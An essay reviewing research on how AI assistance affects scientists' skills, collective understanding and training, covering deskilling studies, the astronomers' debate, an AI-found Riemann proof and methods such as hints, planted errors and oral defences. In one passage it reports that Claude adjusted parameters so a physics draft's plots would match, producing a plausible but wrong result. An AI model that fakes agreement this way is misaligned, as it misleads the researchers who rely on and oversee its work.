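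The claim that researchers are losing skills, or not acquiring them, therefore depends on studies of other people. The programming experiment is the closest comparison, because researchers often have to learn a new programming library under time pressure. The colonoscopy study may be relevant to people who examine microscope slides or satellite images, if its result holds up. None of these studies tested a skill like working out what Mrs D. meant by "that's that done".

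### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Even a proven loss of skill may not matter. Few researchers can extract a square root by hand or use a printed table of logarithms, and their work is no worse for it. Rinta-Kahila points out that satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, but few drivers would give it up. Students who maintain obsolete skills also have less time to learn useful ones.

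Van de Sande and colleagues make a version of this argument for medicine, comparing AI with calculators and autopilot. They think shifting skills from one task to another is harmless as long as institutions preserve the abilities people need when the automation is missing, degraded or misleading. This condition hardly matters for calculators, but it mattered for the accountants, who lost their system. It may also matter in colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues accept that any loss of skill could be greater for sessile serrated lesions, because these growths, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas, take more mental effort to find.

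A tedious task can also be worth doing for what it teaches. Scrolling through pharmacy records taught the student to look for closed pharmacies, whereas extracting square roots is just as dull but teaches little that a researcher will need elsewhere.

By these standards, the student can give up a lot, including formatting references, remembering plotting syntax and converting files. De Freitas and colleagues quote one researcher who gets a complicated plot from ChatGPT in about a minute, and another who uses it to write analysis code and simulations because they are "not an expert on writing code". The first researcher can see whether the plot looks right, but the second is less likely to notice if the analysis is wrong. The second could reasonably learn what the analysis assumes without ever learning to write the code, much as most users of statistical software already do.

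Cleaning data is a harder case. If models became so reliable at it that they never dropped forty patients from a dataset by accident, checking for lost patients would be as outdated as using a table of logarithms. But the student would have to learn about closed pharmacies some other way, or hear about them from someone who already knew.

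## What happens to a discipline when its members understand less of its results

Disciplines spread their knowledge over many people, so no member has to understand everything as long as enough of them can judge one another's work. For example, a referee who has cleaned many datasets can catch mistakes made by a student who has cleaned none. But nobody is responsible for making sure that enough members can do this, and a researcher can slightly reduce their number by making a choice that is sensible for their own career.

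### Two researchers and one field

In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, the cosmologist Minas Karamanis (2026) imagines two doctoral students with similar year-long projects. Alice reads the papers with a pencil in hand and debugs her own code. Bob has an AI agent summarise the papers, fix the code and write the article. Each publishes one solid paper, and a hiring committee could not tell them apart. Karamanis thinks Bob has good reason to use the agent, because academic jobs go to people with many papers and it lets him write three instead of one.

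Suppose Alice and Bob work in the same small field. An example with invented numbers shows how delegating can hurt them both. Whoever delegates gains 3 points, in saved time and extra papers. Each one who practises earns both of them 2 points, because the field then has another person who can find mistakes in papers they both rely on.

| | Bob practises | Bob delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Alice practises | Alice 4, Bob 4 | Alice 2, Bob 5 |
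| Alice delegates | Alice 5, Bob 2 | Alice 3, Bob 3 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice gets one more point by delegating, and the same is true for Bob. So they both delegate and get 3 points each, when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises in a field of *n* people when *b* < *s* < *nb*, where *s* is what a person gains by delegating and *b* is what every member gains from one person's practice.

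The example leaves out any benefit the extra papers have for everyone else. If each delegator's extra papers were also worth 2 points to the other researcher, both would get 5 points by delegating, and the field would be right to delegate. The example also assumes that nobody rewards understanding. If a department gave 2 points to candidates who could explain their methods at an interview, Alice and Bob would both do better by practising.

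Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, describe three ways in which what benefits individual researchers can harm their field. Committees may no longer be able to tell a skilled researcher from a skilled user of AI. Researchers who all use similar tools may study fewer topics and fill the literature with similar work. AI may also take over the tasks people used to learn from. They point out that these problems need different remedies, since making Bob disclose that he used an agent would help the committee but would not teach Bob anything.

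Checking already shows some signs of strain. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one per 2,828 in 2023. Authors who had tried to read these references would have noticed that they didn't exist. In *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026), a feature in *Science*, Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals, says a surge in submissions has made reviewers harder to find.

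Checking also requires people who can recognize a wrong answer. In March 2026, the physicist Matthew Schwartz described supervising Claude through a theoretical physics calculation and getting a publishable paper in two weeks instead of a year. By Karamanis's account, the first draft looked professional but was wrong, and Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match. Schwartz caught this because he had worked out similar terms by hand for decades. Bob would not have known that the draft needed correction, although a late-2026 model may need less of it.

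A field can also run short of people able to judge its results if it stops hiring junior researchers. In *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*, the astrophysicist A. R. Rao (2026) predicts that postdoctoral posts will disappear and doctoral places will follow, because professors will have no reason to pay for routine work that AI can do. The closest data are US payroll records cited by DeBardeleben (2026) in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. They show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers hire fewer of them. The records cover the labour market in general and don't establish that AI is the cause. If laboratories also hired fewer young researchers, each would save a salary, but the whole field would be short of referees fifteen years later.

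### Illusions of understanding

A field could respond to these losses more easily if its members knew what they did not understand. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that AI tools may make such gaps harder to recognize. They describe three illusions of understanding.

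The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that you understand something better than you do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 by asking people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips. People lowered their ratings after trying to write down, step by step, how a device works. Later experiments found that people also feel they understand a phenomenon better when they hear that scientists have explained it, even if they haven't seen the explanation. A researcher who can ask a model to explain anything may easily have the same feeling.

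Researchers under an illusion of exploratory breadth believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that suit their AI tools. The public-health student might test fifty explanations using pharmacy records and feel thorough, although none involves embarrassment, because the records contain no information about it. Researchers under an illusion of objectivity believe that a tool has no point of view, although its training data and its developers' choices give it one.

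Messeri and Crockett fear that these illusions will hide the growth of scientific monocultures, in which science would "produce more but understand less". A farm planted with a single crop gives a large harvest until a pest arrives that eats that crop. A science may become what they call a monoculture of knowing, favouring the questions and methods that suit AI. It may also become a monoculture of knowers, if models replace people with different experiences and points of view.

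Messeri and Crockett argue from psychology and philosophy and did not measure what scientists understand. The closest evidence probably comes from Schroeder and colleagues' coders, who felt they understood the New Yorkers better after seeing suggested labels but did no better on the test questions. But people can have the same illusions when they rely on a clever colleague. The monoculture argument adds a concern about scale, because a large part of the discipline consults a popular model, while a colleague advises only a few dozen people.

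Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that consulting several models instead of one adds little variety. They gave each of 12 frontier models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI about a hundred papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. They then measured how many distinct ideas each set of answers contained. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model contained 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten hypotheses from ten models contained only 3.6. For biology the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

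Bisht and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with people. Ten biologists who had just read the same paper might also propose much the same next experiment. But they would have read different things before it and worked in different laboratories, whereas the models learned from much the same text. Asking the models for less obvious ideas might also help.

### More papers on fewer topics

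The largest study of whether AI narrows science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans published in *Nature* in 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI methods.

Castellacci and colleagues report that scientists who did AI-assisted research published 3.02 times more papers than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. But across science as a whole, AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing papers in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, and comparing how widely they spread. They attribute the narrowing to a move towards areas with plenty of data.

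These results do not prove that AI caused either effect, because scientists chose whether to use it. Those who did may already have been more productive, better funded or in larger groups, and a threefold difference in output is too large to attribute to AI without ruling that out. The narrowing could also be partly due to people who already worked on data-rich topics finding AI most useful. At 4.63%, the narrowing is small, and a field that concentrates on the problems it can now solve is not obviously making a mistake, though it would be worrying if the percentage grew each year.

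The study covers several generations of AI, from early machine learning to generative models. Much of this AI is software that finds patterns in data, such as a program that sorts galaxies by shape. A paper drafted with a chatbot would probably not count as AI-assisted for that reason alone. The study is therefore good evidence about what happens when a field adopts a powerful method for analysing data, but only indirect evidence about what happens when researchers delegate reading and interpretation to a language model.

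Castellacci and colleagues also cite a study of language models by Kusumegi and others, which covered 2.1 million preprints. It found that authors who adopted the models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Complex writing used to be a modest sign of a better paper, but among papers written with language models it had become a sign of a worse one. Referees have therefore lost one of their shortcuts and have to judge the content, while the number of papers is increasing.

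### Proofs that nobody can yet explain

Mathematics is the clearest example of a field that can know a result is correct without understanding it, because a computer can check a proof completely. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rather than a paper in English.

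A Lean proof starts with definitions and a statement of the theorem. Every later step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and a fairly small program checks that it does. People can therefore trust the result without reading the 17 million lines, as long as they trust the checker and make sure that the statement at the top really is the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers and confirmed it the next day.

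Mathematicians can use the result immediately, because over the past century they have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these now hold unconditionally. But they have apparently learned little so far about why the hypothesis is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has done much to promote Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett had earlier checked all the Lean proofs in a large release of mathematics from OpenAI, and cheerfully admits to understanding none of them.

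Buzzard made the remark before 25 November, when a shorter version of 76,000 lines appeared. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed that version too. At 50 lines a page, the original would fill 340,000 pages and the shorter version about 1,500, which a determined group of specialists could read. Specialists clearly want to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk by Thorne, a number theorist, that packed a Cambridge lecture theatre. AI may well help them by shortening the argument further or explaining its parts. The proof is a few weeks old, and it is too early to conclude that nobody will ever understand it.

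The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede draw a stronger conclusion in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that what Claude produced is not yet a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. This seems to be mostly a dispute about the word "proof", since anyone who needs the Riemann hypothesis for another theorem can rely on it either way. But they are right that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. Few results depend on Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, but number theorists still use the methods Andrew Wiles developed to prove it.

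The mathematician Terence Tao had argued in a lecture that summer that his field should care less about who proves a result first and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and simplifying proofs. McBurnett quotes his hope that a result will in time get "its right proof rather than its first proof". DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, from a model that had attempted about 4,000 open problems. If one specialist needed a month to understand each group, digesting the release would take 31 years.

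Physicists had a different experience with a test in the same month. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. It got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under three dollars each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but when the physicists rechecked them, they found that the model was right and the human solutions contained errors.

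This case shows why a field needs experts. The model's answer differed from the answer key, and somebody had to work out which was right. If nobody had been able to follow the calculation, the physicists could have kept their wrong answers or trusted the model because of its record. Trusting the model would have been better here, but either way they would not have learned where their reasoning had failed, and might have repeated the mistake in the next calculation.

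### Is human understanding an aim of science?

Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that researchers' understanding of their results matters even when the results are right. They assume that AI is more accurate and efficient than people at the core tasks of research, so that their argument will still hold as models improve. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. If it produced a vaccine, people should certainly use it, but nobody could say why the vaccine works or continue the research if the oracle went away.

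Heidari and Mohseni conclude that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding. It is collective because the members of a field must grasp everything between them, though no single person has to, and durable if each generation can pass it on. Members must be able to explain and challenge claims, and must keep the skills to work without depending on a particular AI system. Heidari and Mohseni would delegate a task only if the field keeps these abilities, and would leave people to decide which questions matter and what the answers mean for human ends.

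One of their reasons is that understanding is valuable in itself, though some readers will disagree. Another is that a society cannot decide together what to do with knowledge that none of its members can question. They also argue that people who understand why something works can notice when it stops working. Scurvy is a good example, although they don't use it. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice widely in 1795 and nearly eliminated the disease, without anyone knowing about vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had made voyages shorter, so hardly anyone noticed until scurvy crippled a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76.

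Heidari and Mohseni would call the lemon juice finding verified, because the field had checked it by methods it accepted, which today would include replication and formal proof. An understood finding is a verified one that members of the field can also explain, defend and contest. The Riemann hypothesis is verified but not yet understood. Heidari and Mohseni want papers to state whether any human can explain an AI-found result, and whether an argument relies on results that nobody can explain. Researchers would then first try to understand the findings that many others depend on, or whose failure would do the most damage.

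Labels that mark findings as understood could be unreliable, because authors would have a motive to use them and understanding comes in degrees. Heidari and Mohseni reply that colleagues can expose a false claim of understanding by asking questions. This works if the colleagues know enough to ask them.

A more serious difficulty is that insisting on understanding could delay cures. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment that works in trials while researchers find out why it works, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. This reply applies only to treatments that have already been found, so it doesn't address slower discovery. If agents working alone would find a drug two years sooner than a team that keeps its own people in practice, and the drug would save 5,000 lives a year, then 10,000 more people would die if the work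 were left to the team.

For such cases, Heidari and Mohseni propose an urgent track. A democratic process could set understanding aside when the stakes are exceptional, provided the decision is public and researchers return to the result later. But common diseases kill on this scale every year, so either the exception covers much of medicine or following the principle leads to deaths there. Heidari and Mohseni admit that some of this harm remains. Their argument is more convincing where a delay does little harm.

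Another objection is that scientists have always depended on experts whose work they could not check. The public-health student, for example, trusts the statisticians who developed survival models. Heidari and Mohseni reply that some statistician understands those models, and that others can question that person and hold them responsible. Current AI models can answer questions too. If the student follows a model's explanation, a human understands the result and the gap in understanding has closed. If nobody can follow it, the field has only the model's record of being right. That record is enough for using the result, as the philosopher Ortmann, whom Heidari and Mohseni cite, argues about AI in general. The disagreement is therefore about whether a field should want more than results it can use.

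People have always lost skills and understanding. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in the past the understanding usually passed to other people, such as the programmers who wrote the software, and that people still judged the output. AI can take over both the work and the checking. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in the 1970s, nobody could survey all the cases it had checked, but they had devised the strategy and could explain it. Heidari and Mohseni's reply seems right about a result that no human has followed, but it gives no reason to object when the student hands a standard survival model to an agent, as long as enough statisticians still study such models.

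Heidari and Mohseni relied on AI a good deal themselves. They say that Claude Opus 5.5 drafted several passages from points they supplied, and that the wording of their definition and their test came from its suggestions. This is consistent with their position if they can defend every claim in the paper, which readers can check by asking them.

### The astronomers' debate

Astronomy is a useful test of the principle because nobody dies if a discovery about galaxies comes later. Astronomers have argued about the principle since early 2026, prompted by a talk at New York University in September 2025. According to Sokol, the speaker ran an AI system called Denario in the background, and papers it had written kept appearing on the screen behind him. He told an audience of mostly graduate students that nobody needed graduate students any more. One of them, Matthew Daunt, said "I'm not cattle"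 in a meeting with the astrophysicist David Hogg immediately afterwards.

Hogg (2026) starts *Why do we do astrophysics?* from the premise that astrophysics has no clinical value. Since its results help nobody in the short term, Hogg argues, a student matters more than any result the student could produce. Hogg calls the policy of giving the work to machines "let-them-cook" and thinks it would soon end astrophysics as a human activity, because people become astrophysicists only by doing new work themselves.

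He also doubts that people and machines could work side by side. A model can finish a project about 100,000 times faster than a human team, and US astronomers' own computers could run perhaps 10,000 copies at once. Together, the copies could produce a billion times the output of one person, in a field whose members have a duty to read and cite relevant work. Hogg concedes that there may not be a billion good ideas a year, but thinks the machines would dominate anyway.

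He is equally opposed to a ban, which he calls "ban-and-punish". He argues that it would turn astronomers into police and violate academic freedom, and he uses language models himself. He has no policy to propose between the two, only some rules of thumb from colleagues. One is to ask a model only for the kind of help one would ask of a colleague who is not a co-author. Another is never to give readers something that took much less time to write than it takes to read.

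In *Large language models are not the problem* (*Nature Astronomy*), Peiris (2026) blames habits that astronomers had long before ChatGPT: rewarding numbers of papers, leaving code unchecked and using students as labour. Peiris uses Claude to look for flaws in an argument before taking it to a collaborator, and leads a group at Cambridge that reviews AI-written code like any other code. Peiris shares Hogg's concern about systems that run whole projects with nobody following the reasoning, but thinks people wrongly extend it to these other uses.

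Hogg and Peiris agree on much, including disclosure. They disagree most about routine data analysis, which Hogg fears machines will take over. Peiris replies that if a statistical process can replicate someone's contribution, the work "was not sufficiently scientific to begin with". That may be fair to a paper that runs an old program on new data, but it fails as a general test, because it would also dismiss a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if a statistical process could replicate it. Peiris also accepts that people often develop intuition by doing routine tasks, which is a large part of what Hogg wants to protect.

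Peiris better explains why people like Bob delegate, since in the payoff example they respond to what committees reward. But these incentives did less damage when a paper took a year of work, because people learned something even from writing a dull one. A student with an agent can now satisfy the same committee without doing that work.

Rao is more hopeful than either. He assumes that astrophysicists now mostly write papers instead of doing astrophysics, and that AI can write papers but cannot do astrophysics. Once AI can produce any routine paper, he argues, nobody will be able to build a career on routine papers, and researchers will have to go back to hard problems. Rao calls both assumptions extreme and offers no proof of them. The assumption that AI cannot do astrophysics looks doubtful after the autumn's results in mathematics and physics. Rao also expects people to learn the subject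 on the job, but does not explain how a department would choose beginners or who would have time to teach them.

Cecilia Garraffo, who leads the AstroAI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejects Hogg's premise that astronomers do the work for its own sake. "What I love is to chase the truth," she told Sokol. She thinks astronomers should use a tool if it finds the truth sooner, and that holding it back so people can feel they discovered something would be "very narcissistic, in a way". Yet she would like AI to stop improving while people still choose the questions and interpret the answers, so she too seems to value people's part in the work as well as the truth.

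Her deputy, Rafael Martínez-Galarza, would rather spend months on a problem with another person than minutes with a chatbot. He learned to code and to supervise students before AI tools existed, and thinks this lets him use the tools without trusting them blindly. The day after a group discussion in Garraffo's office, he told Sokol that he could turn much of what he discusses with the students into a prompt and get the results much faster. He had not wanted to say this in front of them.

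## Training and working methods that keep judgement in practice

A supervisor who still gives work to students, as Martínez-Galarza does, has to decide how much they may use AI for it. Several methods might let students use a model's help without losing the skill or the habit of checking. Researchers have tested some, mostly on school pupils, online workers and doctors. Others are still only proposals, and none seems to have been tested for as long as a doctorate takes.

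### One's own reading first

A researcher can write down what they think an interview means before asking a model. The public-health student would read Mrs D.'s interview, write a paragraph about why she stopped her tablets, save it, and only then ask for the model's reading. This guards against anchoring and makes the student practise interpretation. The saved paragraph also lets the student see afterwards how the model's reading changed their own.

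Heidari and Mohseni recommend that researchers interpret the material themselves before seeing the model's reading, even when that reading is correct, because a researcher who sees it first skips the work that produces understanding. They call this good practice rather than a rule because, outside a classroom, nobody can observe which reading came first. They cite the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as evidence of anchoring, but that experiment didn't test whether radiologists resist wrong suggestions better after committing to their own rating.

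Experiments that did vary the timing have had conflicting results. The usability evaluators in Wang and Kuang's account benefited more from suggestions that arrived after they had made their own judgement. But Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software made doctors more accurate if they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, and helped very little afterwards. This suggests that people can also anchor on their own first answer.

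Whether it is better to answer before or after seeing the model's answer probably depends on the task. A doctor needs the right diagnosis, and the model may suggest one early that the doctor would never have thought of. The student has no answer key for Mrs D. and needs an interpretation independent enough to disagree with the model's. People who answer first can still take good advice. The physicians who used CORA all answered first, and they still usually switched to its answer when they were wrong and it was right.

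The main drawback is the time this takes. If reading a transcript closely and writing a paragraph takes an hour, forty transcripts take a working week. The student could do this for ten of the forty, chosen at random, to get a rough idea of how often the two readings differ. But Mrs D.'s transcript would have only a one in four chance of being included.

### Hints in place of answers

Developers can instruct a language model to give a stuck learner a hint and withhold the answer, as teachers often do. The aim is to stop learners from copying answers instead of acquiring the skill.

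*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025), reports the best-known trial of this method. The 2024 working paper was titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty maths classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, together covering about 15% of the term's maths.

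In each session, a teacher went over a topic and solved one or more examples on the board. The pupils then practised on problems their teachers had written. Finally, they took an exam without books or laptops, in which each problem closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

The groups differed only in how they practised. Some classes worked with their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4 with instructions to act as a tutor. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model but was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The school had assigned pupils to its ordinary classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

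| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with help | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score, without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

(The scores for the two AI groups are the no-AI average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.)

Pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than the no-AI group in practice but 17% worse in the exam (5.4 points out of 100). Those with GPT Tutor did more than twice as well as the no-AI group in practice and about the same in the exam. The safeguards therefore prevented nearly all of the harm, but pupils with GPT Tutor learned no more than those with a textbook, despite solving far more practice problems. They also thought they had done better in the exam than they had, and pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had done worse.

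Bastani and colleagues sent GPT-4 the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. The pupils might have done worse in the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it, but their exam losses were not significantly larger on problems where GPT-4 tended to reason wrongly. Bastani and colleagues therefore conclude that pupils had mainly used it as a "crutch". The evidence for this is not very firm, because the estimated exam loss on problems that GPT-4 always got right was 3.5 points, which is too uncertain to rule out no loss.

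A late-2026 model would probably get nearly all of these problems right, but that would make copying more tempting. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because the tasks rarely required the newer versions' abilities. How learners use a model may matter more than how good it is, though none of this evidence covers current models.

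GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways, so the trial can't show whether the hints or the teachers' solutions prevented the harm. Other research suggests that hints from a model can teach people something. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a test with 274 participants, in which those who got maths help written by ChatGPT gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's. However, a group with no help is easier to outperform than the Turkish pupils, who had a textbook and had just watched a teacher solve an example. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of disadvantaged students, also reports good results from an AI mentor that was not allowed to supply answers. The study examined how well students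 managed their own learning, which is useful for researchers but isn't a research skill.

GPT Tutor required teachers to write out the solutions and list common mistakes. That is feasible for 57 school exercises, but nobody can write out the solution to a doctoral student's research question in advance. A student could still tell a model to respond to a draft analysis only with questions. The more successful learners in Shen and Tamkin's and in Contractor and Reyes's experiments did something similar by choice, but nobody seems to have tested it as a requirement for researchers.

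### Practice on planted errors

People check a reliable system less because they rarely find errors in it. Teachers can change this by planting errors in the output, letting learners look for them, and then showing them any they missed.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether people check an aid more after seeing it make errors in training. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. They could verify each diagnosis by looking up the relevant readings, and the experimenters counted how many they looked up. Some participants saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Those who had seen the errors checked more afterwards, though still less than they should have. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed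 it tended to be those who had checked least.

No trial appears to have trained researchers this way with a language model and tested them later. The nearest evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where people rejected more wrong advice when they got immediate feedback and were paid for right answers. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

Training people to spot a model's errors requires frequent examples, but a good model makes few errors in real use, which could limit how well the training carries over. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments by the same group, though, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards. Airports use a related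 method, in which software adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners which ones they missed.

A research group could do something similar by having a colleague change a few of the model's codes each week, or drop forty patients from a copy of the dataset. Somebody has to make the errors and, more importantly, remove them all afterwards. Colleagues will also plant the errors they can think of, such as wrong labels, and may forget about omissions. In their letter *The Human Guarantee*, Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) describe a check for both kinds of error in the AI programs that seismologists use to identify when earthquake waves reach an instrument. They recommend inspecting the arrivals the program found and also the stretches of recording where it found none.

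### A pause or a reason

An interface can make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people online, who chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide before seeing it, wait for it, or click to see it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it.

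People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which is a problem for any company that wants to sell them. The obstacles in these designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people who enjoy such thinking less are more likely to over-rely on AI, so the designs give less help to the people more prone to over-reliance.

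Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested seven such techniques on people learning to program with a language model, first with 82 learners and then, after improving the best ones, with another 42. The most effective technique required learners to say what each step of the program should do before seeing the model's code for it, which helped them solve similar problems later without AI. A student could use the same technique for survival analysis by telling an agent how to treat patients with missing dates before seeing the agent's own choice.

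Asking people to approve an agent's plan seems to work less well. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise an agent that planned and carried out everyday tasks such as booking a flight. Participants who could edit the plan before the agent carried it out often trusted it because it sounded plausible. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to judge every citation before they could change their answer, yet they still gave up many correct answers when a citation looked supportive. The extra step evidently doesn't guarantee a proper check, though neither result shows that it is useless.

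Each pause adds seconds to the work, and people can learn to click through it, just as the operators Bainbridge described could write down readings without noticing them. The prompt "Are you sure?" is probably the easiest to ignore. Answering "Which passage counts against this label?" at least requires the researcher to open the transcript, though no trial has compared the two prompts.

### The form of the explanation

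The way a model presents its answer may also affect how well people judge it. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. The cases came from a public quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A control group worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation of how the evidence led to a single diagnosis.

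| Format of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation improved most. Spitzer and colleagues think the visible reasoning helped the radiologists spot the model's mistakes. The last column supports this in one comparison, since radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses more often with the step-by-step explanation than with the ranked list. But they rejected them just as often when they saw hardly any explanation.

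Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it had to write out its reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage, with radiologists right 94.0% of the time, against 95.8% with the ranked list. This comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, and a statistical adjustment for the correctness of the advice still favoured the step-by-step format. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that asking for reasoning improved GPT-4's advice, but weaker evidence that it improved the radiologists' judgement. Current models usually reason before answering without being asked.

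The result for the ranked list should worry researchers who ask a model for rival interpretations. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop trying to think of a sixth. Given five reasons why Mrs D. stopped her tablets, the student might not notice that the real one was missing. Writing down some of one's own reasons before asking the model would be safer. As Spitzer and colleagues concede, the reasoning in a model's step-by-step explanation may not be what produced its answer, so checking the reasoning is no substitute for checking the answer against the evidence. In this experiment, the step-by-step explanation also took three times as many words as the bare diagnosis.

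### Unaided work and permission in stages

Regularly doing some work without AI addresses both the loss of skills and the failure to learn them. There is indirect evidence for this, such as Roediger and Karpicke's finding that people retain a text better if they try to recall it than if they reread it. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US aviation regulator advised pilots to use autopilot less to maintain their own skills. But it is unknown how often a researcher should fit a model or code an interview without AI.

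An oral defence tests whether people understand work they may have done with AI. Heidari and Mohseni want doctoral programmes to use oral defences of methods, analyses performed live, and critiques of unfamiliar papers. They prefer this to trying to find out who used AI, which nobody can verify. If hiring committees did the same, Bob would have a reason to learn his methods. Oral defences take up examiners' time, and people who get nervous or have difficulty speaking may do worse than they deserve. Universities have used oral examinations for centuries, but the effect of these exams on over-reliance is untested.

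Heidari and Mohseni also propose allowing AI use in stages. Early-career researchers would first do the skill-building parts of research without AI, including choosing questions, reading the core literature, choosing and carrying out methods, correcting errors and interpreting results. Senior colleagues would judge when a researcher could both do a part competently and criticise others' attempts at it, without setting a fixed number of repetitions. Meanwhile, a supervisor could allow AI for jobs such as polishing an argument the student had already worked out. As researchers became more competent, they could delegate more to AI, as long as the field kept its understanding and people kept control of its direction.

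The public-health student might prepare the refill data, fit a survival model by hand and explain to the supervisor what would make the model misleading. Once the student had done this well, they could give later survival models to an agent, but would still code interviews by hand. Permission to use an agent should depend more on whether someone has shown the particular skill than on seniority. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers with seven years' experience also learned less about an unfamiliar library when they had AI assistance.

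Nobody has tested staged permissions, and one well-established finding seems to count against them. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that beginners in algebra learned more efficiently by studying worked solutions than by solving the same problems themselves. The advantage fades, and can reverse, as learners gain experience. Requiring novices to work alone might therefore slow their learning. Heidari and Mohseni's rules are largely compatible with this finding, because they concern AI that does the research rather than AI that teaches. The student could ask a model to explain a worked analysis of someone else's data, then analyse the refill records unaided.

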